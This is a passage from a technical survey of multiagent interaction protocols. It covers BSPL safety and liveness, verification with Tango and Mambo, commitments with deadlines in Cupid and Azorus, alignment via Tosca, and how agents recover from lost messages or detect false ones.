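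Permanent bindings also make BSPL harder to use. In HAPN, a designer can release a parameter and give it a new value, so a seller can change its price. This is safe because HAPN assumes that every agent sees the change at the same moment. In BSPL, the designer needs version numbers and, if a price is to be final, a message that rules out later versions. Chopra and colleagues present this as a trade-off between a familiar style of programming and realistic assumptions about the network. The familiar style may well be the better choice for two programs on one machine.

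## If every agent complies, does coordination follow?

A protocol can suit its network perfectly and still be badly designed, in which case the purchase may go wrong even if every agent complies.

Chopra and colleagues give an example in their paper on tools. They take flexible purchase, in which the payment and the shipment may cross, and put a mistake into the Shipment message:

```
BuggyFlexiblePurchase {
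  role Buyer, Seller

  // a finished enactment has settled these
  parameter out ID key, out item, out status, out paid

  // the buyer names an item
  Buyer → Seller: Request[out ID, out item]

  // the seller ships it (the mistake: this should create "status")
  Seller → Buyer: Shipment[in ID, in item, out paid]

  // the buyer pays for it
  Buyer → Seller: Payment[in ID, in item, out paid]
}
```

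Suppose the buyer requests a fig under ID 1 and the request arrives. Both agents now know the ID and the item but not "paid", so the buyer may send Payment, setting "paid" to "yes", and the seller may send Shipment, setting "paid" to "no". If the messages cross, each contradicts its recipient's history. If the agents use adapters like Kiko's, both adapters discard the incoming message, leaving the buyer with no record of the shipment and the seller with no record of the payment.

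Both agents complied with the protocol, so the fault is the protocol designer's. Each agent sent a message that its own history allowed, and receiving a correctly sent message is always correct.

The same slip does further damage. No message creates "status" any more, so no enactment of this protocol can ever be complete.

### Safety and liveness

Singh defined two properties that rule out these faults. Let E(P) again be the set of enactments that protocol P allows, each with one history per role.

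P is safe if, for every E in E(P) and any two messages m and n in E with the same values for the key parameters they share,

m[p] = n[p] for every parameter p that has a value in both.

P is live if

for every E in E(P), there is a complete E′ in E(P) such that E ⊑ E′,

where E ⊑ E′ means that a finite number of sendings and receptions lead from E to E′. An enactment is complete when every public parameter has a value in some role's history.

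(Singh's formal definition of safety covers only enactments that complete. Read literally, it would make the faulty protocol safe, because none of its enactments do. Later work covers all enactments, as the version above does.)

Liveness requires a way to finish from every point that the agents can reach. A protocol with one good path and one dead end is not live. The two properties are also independent of each other, as Singh's examples and the two versions of flexible purchase show:

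| Protocol | Safe? | Live? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible purchase | Yes | Yes | Only one message creates each parameter, and nothing blocks any of them |
| An order that the buyer may cancel while the seller sends the goods | No | Yes | The cancellation and the goods both create "outcome" |
| A purchase in which nobody tells the shipper the address | Yes | No | A rejection completes it, but an acceptance leads to a dead end |
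| Faulty flexible purchase | No | No | Two messages create "paid", and none creates "status" |

The rule for sending prevents a single role from creating the same parameter twice. It can't prevent two roles from each creating it, because neither sees what the other has just sent. Singh concludes that two roles can avoid a conflict only if an earlier choice by one role has already ruled out one of the messages.

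In the purchase protocol with a shipper, for example, the buyer's rejection and the shipper's delivery both create "outcome". The protocol is safe because the shipper can deliver only after the buyer accepts, and the buyer cannot both accept and reject. If the designer deletes the parameter that makes acceptance and rejection exclusive, the buyer can accept and then reject while the delivery is on its way. Faults like this are easy to miss by eye because the edit concerns two of the buyer's messages, while the resulting clash involves a message from the shipper.

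### How Tango checks a protocol

*Tango* (Singh and Christie, 2021) presents a faster way to check both properties. Its verifier builds a tree that starts from empty histories. Each step down a branch adds one sending or reception, so each full branch is one possible enactment.

The difficulty is the number of branches. Flexible purchase has only three messages, but its events can happen in 12 orders. After the buyer sends the request, five events remain: the request arrives, the buyer sends the payment, the payment arrives, the seller sends the shipment, and the shipment arrives. In ten orders, the seller ships after the request arrives. In the other two, the payment arrives first, and the seller ships based on the payment alone, before receiving the request.

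These orders make no difference to safety or liveness, so one of them can stand for all 12. Tango finds such groups in three steps:

1. It works out which events can block which messages. An event blocks a message if it gives the sender a value for one of that message's "out" or "nil" parameters. Receiving a withdrawal, for example, blocks an acceptance that has "nil rescinded".
2. It marks two events as incompatible if at least one is a sending and one of them can block the other, or can block something that the other depends on.
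3. It sorts the events that could happen next into groups with no incompatible pairs. The order within a group doesn't matter, so Tango follows just one. It adds a separate branch for each group.

Singh and Christie sketch a proof that the reduced tree omits nothing important. Every finished branch of the full tree has the same events as some branch of the reduced tree, perhaps in a different order, and the same events leave each role with the same knowledge.

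Tango checks safety by searching for a branch in which two roles create the same parameter. It doesn't compare the values, because they come from private reasoning that no verifier can access. It checks liveness by searching for a branch that ends while a public parameter still has no value.

In the run that Chopra and colleagues published, Tango reduced the 12 maximal paths of the correct flexible purchase to one. (A maximal path is one that no further event can extend.) It examined 7 partial and complete paths instead of 40, and found the protocol live and safe in about a millisecond per check. For the faulty version it gave a counterexample to each property:

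| Property | Path that breaks it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | Buyer sends Request, buyer sends Payment, seller receives Payment, seller receives Request | The seller already knows "paid", so it may not ship, and "status" has no value |
| Safety | Buyer sends Request, buyer sends Payment, seller receives Request, seller sends Shipment | Both roles have created "paid" |

The gains are much greater for larger protocols. For the HL7 procedure for ordering laboratory tests, Singh and Christie report that the number of branches fell from 17,814 to 14 and the time from 71 seconds to 76 milliseconds.

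### What liveness leaves open

Liveness means that the agents can still finish, not that they will. The six-message Purchase is safe and live, but a seller that never delivers a message still complies, because the rule for sending never requires an agent to send one. Singh adds that an enactment of a live protocol may stall because the network loses a message.

His liveness check therefore assumes that agents keep sending until they have nothing left to send, and that every message arrives. Under the same assumptions, a purchase must finish. Each of the six messages creates at least one parameter, so an agent can send it only once for a given ID. That allows at most twelve events, six sends and six receipts, so eventually no more events are possible. Liveness guarantees that some series of events leads from that point to a complete enactment. Since no events remain, the enactment must already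 be complete.

The argument holds only if the number of events is limited. If a protocol lets two agents keep exchanging counteroffers, each with a new version number, they could haggle forever, even though either could end the negotiation at any moment.

### An acceptance and a withdrawal that cross

Even a finished enactment of a safe protocol can leave the parties at odds. Take the Purchase in which the seller may withdraw its offer, with a "nil" on each side:

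```
Seller → Buyer: Rescind[in ID, in item, in price, out rescinded,
                        nil decision]
Buyer → Seller: Accept[in ID, in item, in price, out decision, out address,
                       nil rescinded]
```

Each "nil" takes effect only when the other side's message arrives. If the two messages cross, the histories change like this:

| Event | Buyer knows | Seller knows |
|---|---|---|
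| The Offer has arrived | ID, item, price | ID, item, price |
| Buyer sends Accept | ID, item, price, decision, address | ID, item, price |
| Seller sends Rescind | ID, item, price, decision, address | ID, item, price, rescinded |
| Accept arrives | ID, item, price, decision, address | All six |
| Rescind arrives | All six | All six |

Accept passes the buyer's check because the buyer knows the three "in" parameters and none of "decision", "address" and "rescinded". Rescind passes the seller's check for a similar reason. Only Accept creates "decision" and only Rescind creates "rescinded", so no parameter gets two values. The agents can still complete the enactment, since the seller knows the address and may deliver, and the buyer may then pay.

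Both agents comply and the protocol is safe and live, yet the parties disagree about what they owe each other. The buyer accepted an offer that was still open as far as it could tell, but the seller had already withdrawn it when the acceptance arrived. The buyer may wait at home for a fig that the seller has sold to somebody else. *Tosca* treats this kind of disagreement as a third failure, alongside deadlock and inconsistent messages.

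If a designer had both messages create "decision" to make them exclusive, the messages could still cross. The race would then be a safety violation, which Tango would at least report.

A better remedy is to let one role decide the outcome. Singh and Christie do this in a protocol where the buyer may cancel an order while the seller ships it. The cancellation takes effect only if it reaches the seller before the seller ships. If it arrives later, the seller can no longer confirm it, and only the buyer's payment can complete the order. The buyer may not like this outcome, but both parties can work out the state of the order.

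### The full conditional

Chopra and colleagues wrote that if all agents complied, the desired coordination would follow. On one reading this is true of any protocol: compliant agents produce only the enactments that the protocol allows. But the faulty flexible purchase passes that test too, so it can't be all that anyone desires. Stronger results need further assumptions:

| Result | Protocol | Network | Agents |
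|---|---|---|---|
| Only permitted enactments occur | Any | Delivers only messages that agents sent, uncorrupted | All comply |
| No parameter ever has two values | Safe | As above | All comply |
| The agents can always still finish | Live | As above, and able to deliver whatever they send | All comply |
| The agents do finish | Live, with a limited number of events in each enactment | As above, and every message eventually arrives | All comply, and each goes on sending until it has nothing left to send |
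| They finish with consistent information and a result the designers want | As above, and also safe, with every finished enactment meeting the designers' requirements | As above | As above |

The last row is the closest to what the thesis promises. In one line:

compliance + safety + liveness + limited length + the right requirements + delivery + continued sending ⇒ the desired coordination.

(In a language that specifies the order of messages, the protocol must also be realizable on the network in use.)

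Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. The designer can check the protocol once, before anybody builds an agent. Agents can resend lost messages, since BSPL permits repeats. An adapter like the one Christie and colleagues built can keep a principal's own agent compliant. But no principal can make somebody else's agent keep sending messages, and compliance, as the 2020 paper defines it, does not require it to. This is the largest gap between the thesis and the full conditional. The requirements leave a smaller gap, which designers have tools to address.

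### Giving one side priority

*Langshaw* lets designers settle conflicts such as the Rescind race in the protocol itself. The designer lists the actions each role can take and adds three kinds of rule. A "sayso" states who may set an attribute, and who has priority if several roles may. A "nono" marks two actions that must not both happen. A "nogo" is a one-way version, in which the first action prevents the second from happening later.

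The withdrawn offer might look like this:

```
Withdrawal
who Buyer, Seller

// complete once the outcome has a value
what ID key, outcome

do
  Seller: Offer(ID, item, price)
  Buyer:  Accept(ID, item, price, outcome)
  Seller: Rescind(ID, Offer, outcome)

sayso
  Seller: item
  Seller: price
  // either may set the outcome, but the buyer has priority
  Buyer > Seller: outcome

nono
  Accept Rescind
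```

Langshaw's rules describe the agents as if they acted on one shared record. If the buyer's acceptance or the seller's withdrawal is already on the record, the nono blocks the other. If the buyer and seller attempt these actions at the same moment, both attempts would set the outcome. The buyer has priority, so its acceptance succeeds and the withdrawal has no effect.

A nono stops an agent from taking an action that conflicts with one of its own or with one already on the record, but two agents can still take conflicting actions at the same moment. *Langshaw* includes a purchase protocol in which the buyer can reject just as the shipper delivers, and its verifier finds the protocol unsafe. A sayso can resolve such conflicts by giving one agent priority, but not if the priorities are split. If the buyer has priority over the item and the seller over the price, and both try to set both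 at once, neither attempt succeeds.

Real agents have no shared record, so a compiler translates the protocol into BSPL, replacing priority with explicit permission. In the example above, the buyer would either set the outcome itself or send the seller an extra parameter, outcome@Seller, that gives it the right to do so. The seller could not withdraw until this parameter arrived, so Accept and Rescind could never cross. *Langshaw* argues that every enactment of the translated protocol matches one under the simpler rules. If so, a protocol that is safe on the shared record is also safe on the network.

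However, the seller can no longer withdraw on its own. A buyer that neither accepts nor hands over the right keeps the offer open indefinitely. With the priority reversed, the buyer would need the seller's permission to accept. One of them has to give up the power to act alone, as Singh's point about two roles implied, but Langshaw at least has the designer choose which one. Making this choice as a business decision seems better than leaving it to whichever message arrives first.

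### Checking what the designers want

Safety and liveness apply to every protocol. Chopra, Christie and Singh, in *Requirement Patterns for Engineering Multiagent Interaction Protocols*, add requirements that are specific to one. Their verifier, Mambo, extends Tango with a small query language whose main words are "and", "or", "no" and "before". A designer who never wants a withdrawn deal could write

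no Accept or no Rescind

and ask whether this is true of every enactment. The crossing messages would make it false, so this query would expose a race that the safety and liveness checks pass.

Their main example, Sale, has a buyer, a seller, a bank and a shipper, and 639 enactments. It handles withdrawal through a pattern called Concede. These are the three messages that matter:

```
// the seller asks to withdraw
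Seller → Buyer: rescind[in ID, in item, in price, out bail,
                        nil payinfo, nil instruction]
// the buyer agrees, which ends the sale
Buyer → Seller: rescindAck[in ID, in item, in price, in bail,
                           nil authcode, out outcome]
// or the buyer has already told its bank to pay
Buyer → Bank: pay[in ID, in price, nil bail, in acc, out authcode]
```

If the buyer receives the withdrawal before paying, it can acknowledge the withdrawal but can no longer pay. A buyer that has already paid can't acknowledge it, so the sale goes ahead and the seller must either ship the item or refund the money. Paying and acknowledging can't conflict because the buyer makes both choices. Unlike the compiled Langshaw protocol, Sale lets the seller ask to withdraw without waiting for permission, although the buyer can delay the answer.

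Chopra and colleagues checked Sale against eleven requirements, each in less than 45 milliseconds, and report that it met nine. It failed Concede because a seller that has received a rejection can still send a pointless withdrawal, which the buyer can't acknowledge. They consider this harmless, since the rejection has already settled the outcome, and think preventing it would complicate the protocol for no gain. Sale also failed Flexibility, which requires that the goods be able to arrive before the money, because the seller needs the payment information to ship. If the stakeholders want to allow this, the designer can remove that dependency and block shipping after a withdrawal instead.

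One of the nine passes is doubtful. The Late Action requirement forbids the buyer to accept after receiving a withdrawal, but in the protocol as printed, only "pay" has "nil bail", so the buyer may receive the withdrawal and then accept. The tested version may have been different. Either way, even the language's designers can easily overlook a missing "nil".

Requirements of this kind can refer only to messages, parameters and their order. They can ensure that a refund follows if payment is made but delivery is not, but they can't ensure that the refund is large enough. The designer also has to think of them. A designer who never imagined that an acceptance and a withdrawal might cross in transit would have no reason to write the query that reveals it.

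### Compliance as a relation between two parties

Other researchers build the absence of deadlock into the meaning of compliance. Bartoletti, Scalas and colleagues (2016), in *Honesty by Typing*, let each party advertise a contract, which describes the messages it promises to send and receive. Compliance is then a relation between two contracts. Contracts C and D are compliant if no conversation between them can reach

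- a deadlock, in which neither party can move although they haven't both finished, or
- a state in which some message will stay unread forever.

Under this definition, a contract is compliant only in relation to another party's contract. A seller's contract might be compliant with one buyer's but not another's. Two contracts that are compliant with each other can't get stuck, so much of what we would have to argue to support the thesis is true by definition.

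Whether agents are compliant can also depend on how the network handles messages. Suppose the buyer's contract is to send the payment and then receive the shipment, while the seller's is to send the shipment and then receive the payment. They deadlock if messages are synchronous, since each waits for the other to receive, but they are compliant if messages are asynchronous, because both can send first and read later.

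Bartoletti and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide compliance in the synchronous case, where there are only finitely many states to check. In the asynchronous case, no algorithm can decide it for every pair of contracts. Unread messages can accumulate without limit, and two contracts can use them as memory. One party sends symbols and the other echoes them back, which is enough to simulate any computer program. Deciding compliance would therefore mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. Synchronous compliance implies asynchronous compliance, so the synchronous check is a safe substitute, but it rejects some pairs that comply asynchronously, including the buyer and seller above.

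Tango avoids this problem, even though BSPL is asynchronous. It checks one enactment at a time, and each message can occur only once in an enactment, so messages don't accumulate.

A program may not keep the promises in its contracts. Bartoletti and colleagues therefore define a second property, honesty. A program is honest if it keeps its contracts whoever it deals with. In their example, a shop orders bananas from a distributor on behalf of a buyer. The buyer then cancels, as the contract allows, and the shop forgets to tell the distributor. The shop is dishonest because it stays silent when it owes the distributor a payment or a cancellation. Under the 2020 definition of compliance, this silence would not be a fault. No algorithm can recognize every honest program either, but they give a check that accepts only honest programs, though it also rejects some honest ones. An owner could use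 such a check to show that its agent will send the messages it has promised to send, which compliance with a BSPL protocol does not show.

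## Can an agent follow the protocol and still break its commitments?

Suppose the buyer accepts the seller's price of 10 for the fig, the seller leaves the fig on the porch, and the buyer never pays. The buyer has sent no forbidden message, so under the 2020 definition it complies with Purchase no matter how long the seller waits.

The buyer has broken a promise, and BSPL has no notation for promises. Chopra and colleagues specify them separately, in a description of what the messages mean. In the full version of their architecture, each agent also has a "meaning computer", which works out from the agent's history what the parties owe each other. Chopra and colleagues consider this social meaning essential to whether a system is correct for its application, and they use commitments as their example.

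### A promise with deadlines

A commitment is a promise from one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. It has a condition and a promised result, and researchers write it as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). By accepting an offer, the buyer takes on

C(Buyer, Seller, delivery, payment),

which means that if the seller delivers, the buyer will pay. Chopra and colleagues add deadlines in Cupid, a language for commitments that Chopra and Singh published in 2015 (the comments are new):

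```
// a promise from the buyer to the seller
commitment Deliver-Payment Buyer to Seller
  // accepting the offer makes the promise
  create Accept
  // delivery within three days of that makes payment due
  detach Deliver[, Accept + 3]
  // payment within three days of delivery keeps the promise
  discharge Payment[, Deliver + 3]
```

(Their prose counts the last three days from the payment itself, which must be a slip.)

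Accept creates the commitment. Delivery in time detaches it, so the condition now holds and the buyer owes the money outright. Payment in time discharges it. If the delivery doesn't come in time, the commitment expires. If the delivery comes in time but the payment doesn't, the buyer violates the commitment. The buyer has promised nothing about a fig that arrives on the fourth day, so a designer would probably want a second commitment to cover late deliveries.

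*Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), a method for programming agents that reason about commitments, gives exact rules for the deadlines. An event must occur strictly before the deadline, and a violation is dated to the deadline that was missed. The table applies these rules to a seller's log of two purchases, a fig (ID 1) and jam (ID 2).

| Time | Event in the seller's log | Commitment for ID 1 | Commitment for ID 2 |
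|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 10:00 | Receives Accept for both | Created, delivery due before 4 June, 10:00 | Created, delivery due before 4 June, 10:00 |
| 3 June, 15:00 | Sends Deliver for both | Detached, payment due before 6 June, 15:00 | Detached, payment due before 6 June, 15:00 |
| 5 June, 09:00 | Receives Payment for ID 1 | Discharged | Detached |
| 6 June, 15:00 | None | Discharged | Violated |
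| 8 June, 12:00 | Receives Payment for ID 2 | Discharged | Still violated |

Both payments are correct under the protocol, including the late one. No message marks the violation on 6 June. The software in *Azorus* can notify an agent when a commitment changes stage, but as the rules are written, it looks for changes only when the agent sends or receives a message. The seller would therefore learn of the violation on 8 June, when the late payment arrived. A programmer who wants the seller to find out on 6 June has to make it query the software that day.

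Commitments can also restrict values, which BSPL does not restrict. In the main example in *Azorus*, a buyer pays through a bank, and the seller's promise to ship takes effect only if the payment is at least the price. A transfer of 1 for a fig priced at 10 is a legal message, but it does not oblige the seller to ship. A second promise can depend on whether the first is kept. If the seller is paid and then fails to ship in time, it owes a refund of at least the amount paid.

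The protocol is still necessary. In the same example, shipment and refund both create the parameter "Status", so the seller can send only one of them. Chopra and colleagues show that a seller programmed with the commitments alone might send both. A seller programmed with the protocol alone might ship in response to a payment that arrived after the seller's promise had expired.

### Compliance as keeping promises

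An older definition, from Venkatraman and Singh's 1999 paper *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, would have counted the buyer who never pays as noncompliant, because it judged agents by what they did about their commitments. Venkatraman and Singh also required each agent to follow the message rules for its role, and assumed that a "proxy", much like the later adapter, made it do so. The 2020 definition keeps the message rules but leaves commitments to the specification of meaning.

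One example is a fish market. An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder answers Yes or No. If exactly one bidder says Yes, that bidder gets the fish. If several do, the auctioneer raises the price, and if nobody does, lowers it. By announcing a price, the auctioneer commits to selling at that price if exactly one bidder says Yes. By saying Yes, a bidder commits to paying if it gets the fish. Some events cancel these commitments. For example, a bidder owes nothing if the fish is spoiled.

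To check compliance, an observer needs to know what happened and in what order, but no agent sees the whole market. Venkatraman and Singh use vector clocks to track the order of events. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system. It raises its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets each counter in its list to the larger of its current value and the value in the message.

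In one run, the auctioneer asks for 50 and both bidders decline. The first bidder's No carries the counters [1, 2, 0] and the second's carries [2, 0, 2], in the order auctioneer, first bidder, second bidder. One list is later than another if none of its counters is lower and at least one is higher. Neither of these lists is later than the other, so the auctioneer can tell that neither bidder could have been reacting to the other's answer. An agent builds a partly ordered record of this kind from the messages it has sent and received, then tests the commitments against it. The commitments are written as formulas in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually".

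Testing a partial record gives the same result as testing the complete one if the agent has seen every commitment that the formula mentions. Venkatraman and Singh ensure that creditors see what they need by requiring, for instance, that a debtor who transfers a commitment to another agent tell both the creditor and the new debtor. They prove that the creditor always sees the messages that create and resolve a commitment.

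This lets the auctioneer establish that a bidder who said Yes and then backed out is cheating. But a bidder who says Yes and gets no fish can't tell whether the auctioneer broke its promise, because another bidder may also have said Yes, which would have released the auctioneer from it. The two bidders could find out by pooling their records. In a traditional market, where everybody shouts, anyone within earshot could find out alone.

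The method assumes that messages arrive and that agents don't forge the counters. It can show that an agent has misbehaved, but not that the agent's design is correct, since an agent that behaves well in one run might cheat in the next.

Singh and Chopra's *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems* (2009) defines compliance as discharging commitments. It also identifies a condition that the fish market lacks. If a promise has no deadline, a creditor can never be sure that the debtor has broken it, because the payment may still come. If there is a deadline, and messages reveal whether the debtor has performed, a creditor dealing with one other party will find out whether the promise was kept. The paper calls a protocol transparent if every role can check its debtors in this way.

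Transparency is easy to lose when designers combine protocols. *Composing and verifying commitment-based multiagent protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) shows that even if every creditor can check its debtors in each of the original protocols, some creditor may be unable to do so in the combined one.

The message rules can also be stricter than the commitments. The customer who pays early to get a tax deduction breaks the rules of Purchase but keeps every commitment. Singh and Chopra side with this customer because they regard the usual order of payment and delivery as a guideline unless some commitment requires it. Similarly, a restaurant patron who pays before eating has done nothing wrong.

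The commitment test is more relevant to a principal deciding whether to trade with somebody, but it is harder to apply because it needs deadlines and a way to learn what happened. Passing it also doesn't guarantee that a trade takes place. In *Azorus*, the buyer promises to pay if the seller ships, and the seller promises to ship if the buyer pays. If each waits for the other, both promises expire and there is no sale, even though neither side has violated a commitment. Chopra and colleagues suggest that one side might move first if it trusts the other or if the sum is small, but they leave methods for designing such agents to future work.

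### When the parties disagree about what is owed

All of this supposes that debtor and creditor agree on which commitments exist. Each works this out from its own history, and the histories differ while messages are in transit. Agents are aligned if the differences do no harm. The definition in *Tosca* treats the two sides differently:

- if the creditor concludes that a commitment is created, detached or violated, the debtor must conclude the same;
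- if the debtor concludes that it is discharged or expired, the creditor must conclude the same.

Created, detached and violated commitments strengthen what the creditor expects, so the debtor has to know about them. A debtor who thinks it owes more than the creditor expects causes no trouble. Applied to the Deliver-Payment commitment, the definition gives:

| Moment | Seller (creditor) concludes | Buyer (debtor) concludes | Aligned? |
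|---|---|---|---|
| Accept is in transit | Nothing | Created | Yes |
| Accept has arrived | Created | Created | Yes |
| Deliver is in transit | Detached | Created | No |
| Deliver has arrived | Detached | Detached | Yes |
| Payment is in transit | Detached | Discharged | No |
| Payment has arrived | Discharged | Discharged | Yes |

Here every disagreement ends when the next message arrives, but with a third party a disagreement may never end, even when both sides reason correctly from what they know. In an example from *Tosca*, a merchant quotes a price and promises to have the goods shipped within five time units of payment, if the customer pays within ten time units of the quote. The customer pays into an escrow service, which holds the money for the merchant. Suppose the quote goes out at time 0 and the customer pays at time 4. The customer expects the goods before time 9 and, when they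 don't come, concludes that the merchant has broken its promise. The merchant has seen no payment, so at time 10 it concludes that its promise has expired.

Singh and Chopra point out that alignment and compliance are separate properties. A buyer may agree that it owes 10 and still refuse to pay.

### What the protocol has to supply

Chopra and colleagues require an agent to base every conclusion about what the parties owe on messages it has sent or received. Each Accept creates a separate commitment, so each commitment needs an identifier, which must come from the messages. Early work on commitments used arbitrary identifiers unconnected to the messages, but Chopra and Singh showed in 2009 that such schemes don't work for reasoning about commitments.

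The item and the price must also stay fixed for the life of the commitment, or the two sides might disagree about whether a payment was enough. BSPL's keys and permanent bindings meet both needs.

The escrow example has identifiers and fixed values and still goes wrong, because the merchant is missing a message. *Tosca* is a method for adding such messages automatically. It takes a BSPL protocol and a set of commitments, and works through each commitment to find the messages on which its stages depend. Where a party needs to know about a message that it neither sends nor receives, *Tosca* adds a copy from the original sender. For the escrow payment, the result is roughly:

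```
// the customer pays the escrow service
Customer → Escrow: PayEscrow[in ID, out payment]

// the added message: the customer tells the merchant
Customer → Merchant: ForwardPayEscrow[in ID, in payment, out forwarded]
```

The added message creates only one new parameter, which no other message uses, so it can't conflict with anything. A safe protocol therefore stays safe, and a live one stays live. The main theorem is that from any point in an enactment, the agents can reach a state in which they are aligned. As with liveness, this doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, if a customer never forwards the payment, the merchant won't know about it.

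The theorem also assumes that both parties learn of each message in time to draw the same conclusions. In *Tosca*, an agent dates a message by when it learned of it, so if the customer's notice reached the merchant at time 11, the merchant would count the payment as late, and the two would disagree again. *Tosca* therefore recommends deadlines about ten times longer than the largest message delay or difference between clocks. The three days in the fig example are ample. The shortest deadline in *Azorus* is two seconds, which would be tight on a slow network.

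Forwarding messages also would not settle the case where the acceptance and withdrawal cross, because the buyer and the seller already have the same two messages and disagree only about which came first.

*Azorus* addresses how to program each agent. Its tool generates an adapter from a BSPL protocol and a set of Cupid commitments, and this adapter also tracks the stage of each commitment for the agent. A developer can program a seller to ship when its promise to ship has taken effect and the item is in stock, and to refund the money when the item is out of stock. The seller can also check which of its promises it will break within the next ten seconds unless it acts. The adapter has access only to its own agent's messages, so it does not prevent misalignment, and Chopra and colleagues suggest combining it with methods such as *Tosca*. In mid-2025, they still listed Azorus as alpha software,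 while Tango, the verifier for message rules, was stable.

### Contracts on a shared ledger

Companies may prefer to keep one authoritative record of their commitments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*. The companies' language-model agents negotiate and propose changes. A shared runtime checks the proposals, requests each company's consent and keeps a ledger of the obligations in force.

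The main concern is what happens to old promises when the parties change a contract. Suppose a road closure delays a delivery, and the logistics agent proposes a new date. The buyer has already promised to pay after accepting the goods, but the proposal doesn't mention payment. One party may think the old payment terms still apply, while another thinks the new agreement replaced them. The runtime therefore takes the list of outstanding obligations from the ledger rather than the proposal, and rejects any change that doesn't address all of them.

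Wang and colleagues tested this guard by running the same 100 simulated cases with and without it. Half were ordinary cases, and half contained a trap that made an obligation likely to be dropped. An outcome counted as correct if the final ledger matched what the case required, including the treatment of every obligation. The system got 37 of the 50 trap cases right (74%) with the guard and 16 (32%) without it. It got 30 of the 50 ordinary cases right with or without the guard.

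The difference on the trap cases is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from comparing one system with and without the guard, so it doesn't show whether contracts work better than other ways of coordinating. In 24 pairs of runs, only the version with the guard succeeded. In 17 of those, the version without it had looped or stopped early, so much of the benefit may have come from the guard's feedback keeping the agents on track. A later audit with ten new trap cases found nine correct outcomes in each version, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a check on the process rather than a second estimate.

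Their other comparisons are mixed. In a separate experiment, showing the agents an explicit list of commitments raised the number of correct outcomes from 0 to 23 out of 60. But results were worse with a guard that keeps conditional promises on the list before their conditions come true. On the guard's own trap cases, agents reached 1 correct outcome out of 50 with it and 10 without it. Their runtime produced 53 correct outcomes out of 477, and a system assembled from separate modules produced 54.

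The shared ledger also makes this architecture different from the one Chopra and colleagues have in mind. The runtime determines which obligations are in force, and a change takes effect for everybody at once, so the agents don't have to reconstruct the state of each commitment from separate histories, which is what causes misalignment. Wang and colleagues leave whoever deploys the system to keep copies of the ledger consistent, and they did not test companies that answer requests for consent after unpredictable delays. The companies must also agree on who runs the ledger. If a buyer and a seller can't agree on that, they have to keep separate records and need something like *Tosca*'s forwarded messages to keep those records consistent.

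## What happens when an agent stays silent, fails or violates the protocol?

Suppose a seller has shipped a fig and heard nothing for a week. The buyer may have sent a payment message that the network delayed or lost, or may never have sent one. The seller can't tell which, as Chopra and colleagues point out. If the buyer's agent had crashed, it would look the same to the seller.

TCP resends lost data until the receiving computer acknowledges it, so it helps only if the buyer did send the payment. Christie adds that TCP's acknowledgements carry almost no meaning, because the networking software produces them without any decision by the agent. They confirm that data arrived, not that the agent has read the message or intends to act on it.

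Mandrake, a programming model in Christie's dissertation, leaves recovery to the agents. It treats a fault as a disappointed expectation: an agent expected some information and hasn't received it, whatever the reason. The programmer writes a policy for what to do next. A seller's policy might be:

```
// repeat the shipment notice until the buyer pays
- action: remind Buyer of Shipment until Payment
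  // at midnight every day
  when: 0 0 * * *
  // then give up
  max tries: 5
```

The reminder replaces the first notice if that notice was lost. It also prompts the buyer to send the payment if the buyer forgot, or to resend it if it was lost.

Reminders are safe to send in BSPL because a duplicate message adds no information for the receiver. A buyer that has already paid can only resend the original payment message, because the parameter "paid" already has a value.

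A reminder to one agent isn't always enough. In Christie's main example, a patient sends a complaint to a doctor, the doctor sends a prescription to a pharmacist, and the pharmacist supplies the medicine. If no medicine arrives, the patient doesn't know which of the two is causing the delay. Christie adds a message in which the doctor copies the prescription to the patient. The copy shows how far the treatment has progressed, and another message lets the patient forward it to the pharmacist without going back to the doctor. Both messages become part of the protocol, so the agents don't need a separate agreement about them.

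Christie tested resending by agents in a simulated warehouse, using a related programming model called PoT. A merchant created an order every five milliseconds and resent its messages every second until it received confirmation that the goods were packed. These agents used UDP, which doesn't guarantee delivery. The test compared them with MQTT, a messaging system that relied on TCP to resend lost messages. The agents that did their own resending completed more orders per second at every rate of packet loss tested, and beyond 50% loss MQTT completed none. Real networks rarely lose more than a few percent of packets, so MQTT's slowdown at low loss rates matters more. However, the test ran on a single computer, so it avoided the congestion that resending can cause on a busy network.

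A separate test of Mandrake simulated 1,000 medical complaints with up to a quarter of an agent's messages lost, and Mandrake's reminders recovered from the losses in every setting. Neither test included an agent that had decided not to answer. Reminders can't make a buyer like that pay, so after the fifth one the seller must write off the fig or find another way to pressure the buyer.

### False messages that a receiver can detect

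An agent can also send a message that the protocol forbids. The receiver's adapter offers what Christie calls "some protection", since it discards incoming messages that contradict its history. How much protection this gives depends on what the receiver already knows. In the purchase through a bank, the buyer's request to its bank creates "txinfo", which the bank needs before it can pay the seller:

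```
Bank → Seller: Transfer[in ID, in txinfo, out payment]
```

If the bank sends two transfers for ID 1 with different payment values, the second contradicts the first and the seller's adapter discards it.

Suppose the bank sends a transfer that the buyer never requested. This breaks the protocol, because the bank made up a value for "txinfo" instead of learning it from the buyer. The seller has never seen "txinfo", so it has nothing to compare the value with. Its adapter accepts the message and produces a Deliver form, and the seller may ship a fig that nobody has paid for.

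The designer could have the buyer send the seller a copy of "txinfo", so that a made-up value would contradict the copy. But the seller would have to wait for the copy before shipping, and a buyer and bank working together could still agree on a false value.

An agent that detects a contradiction can't always tell who caused it. Suppose the transfer also carried the price, and the seller offered the fig at 10 but received a transfer for 8. The bank may have changed the price, or the buyer may have given the bank the wrong price. In the second case the bank complied, because it passed on what it knew. The contradiction proves that somebody cheated only if the protocol is safe, since compliant agents can contradict each other under an unsafe protocol.

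A receiver also can't detect a sender that ignores a "nil". If a buyer receives the seller's withdrawal of an offer but accepts anyway, the seller can't distinguish this from an honest acceptance sent before the withdrawal arrived. The definition by Christie and colleagues leaves "nil" out of the check on incoming messages, which is right because checking it against the seller's history would discard the honest acceptance too.

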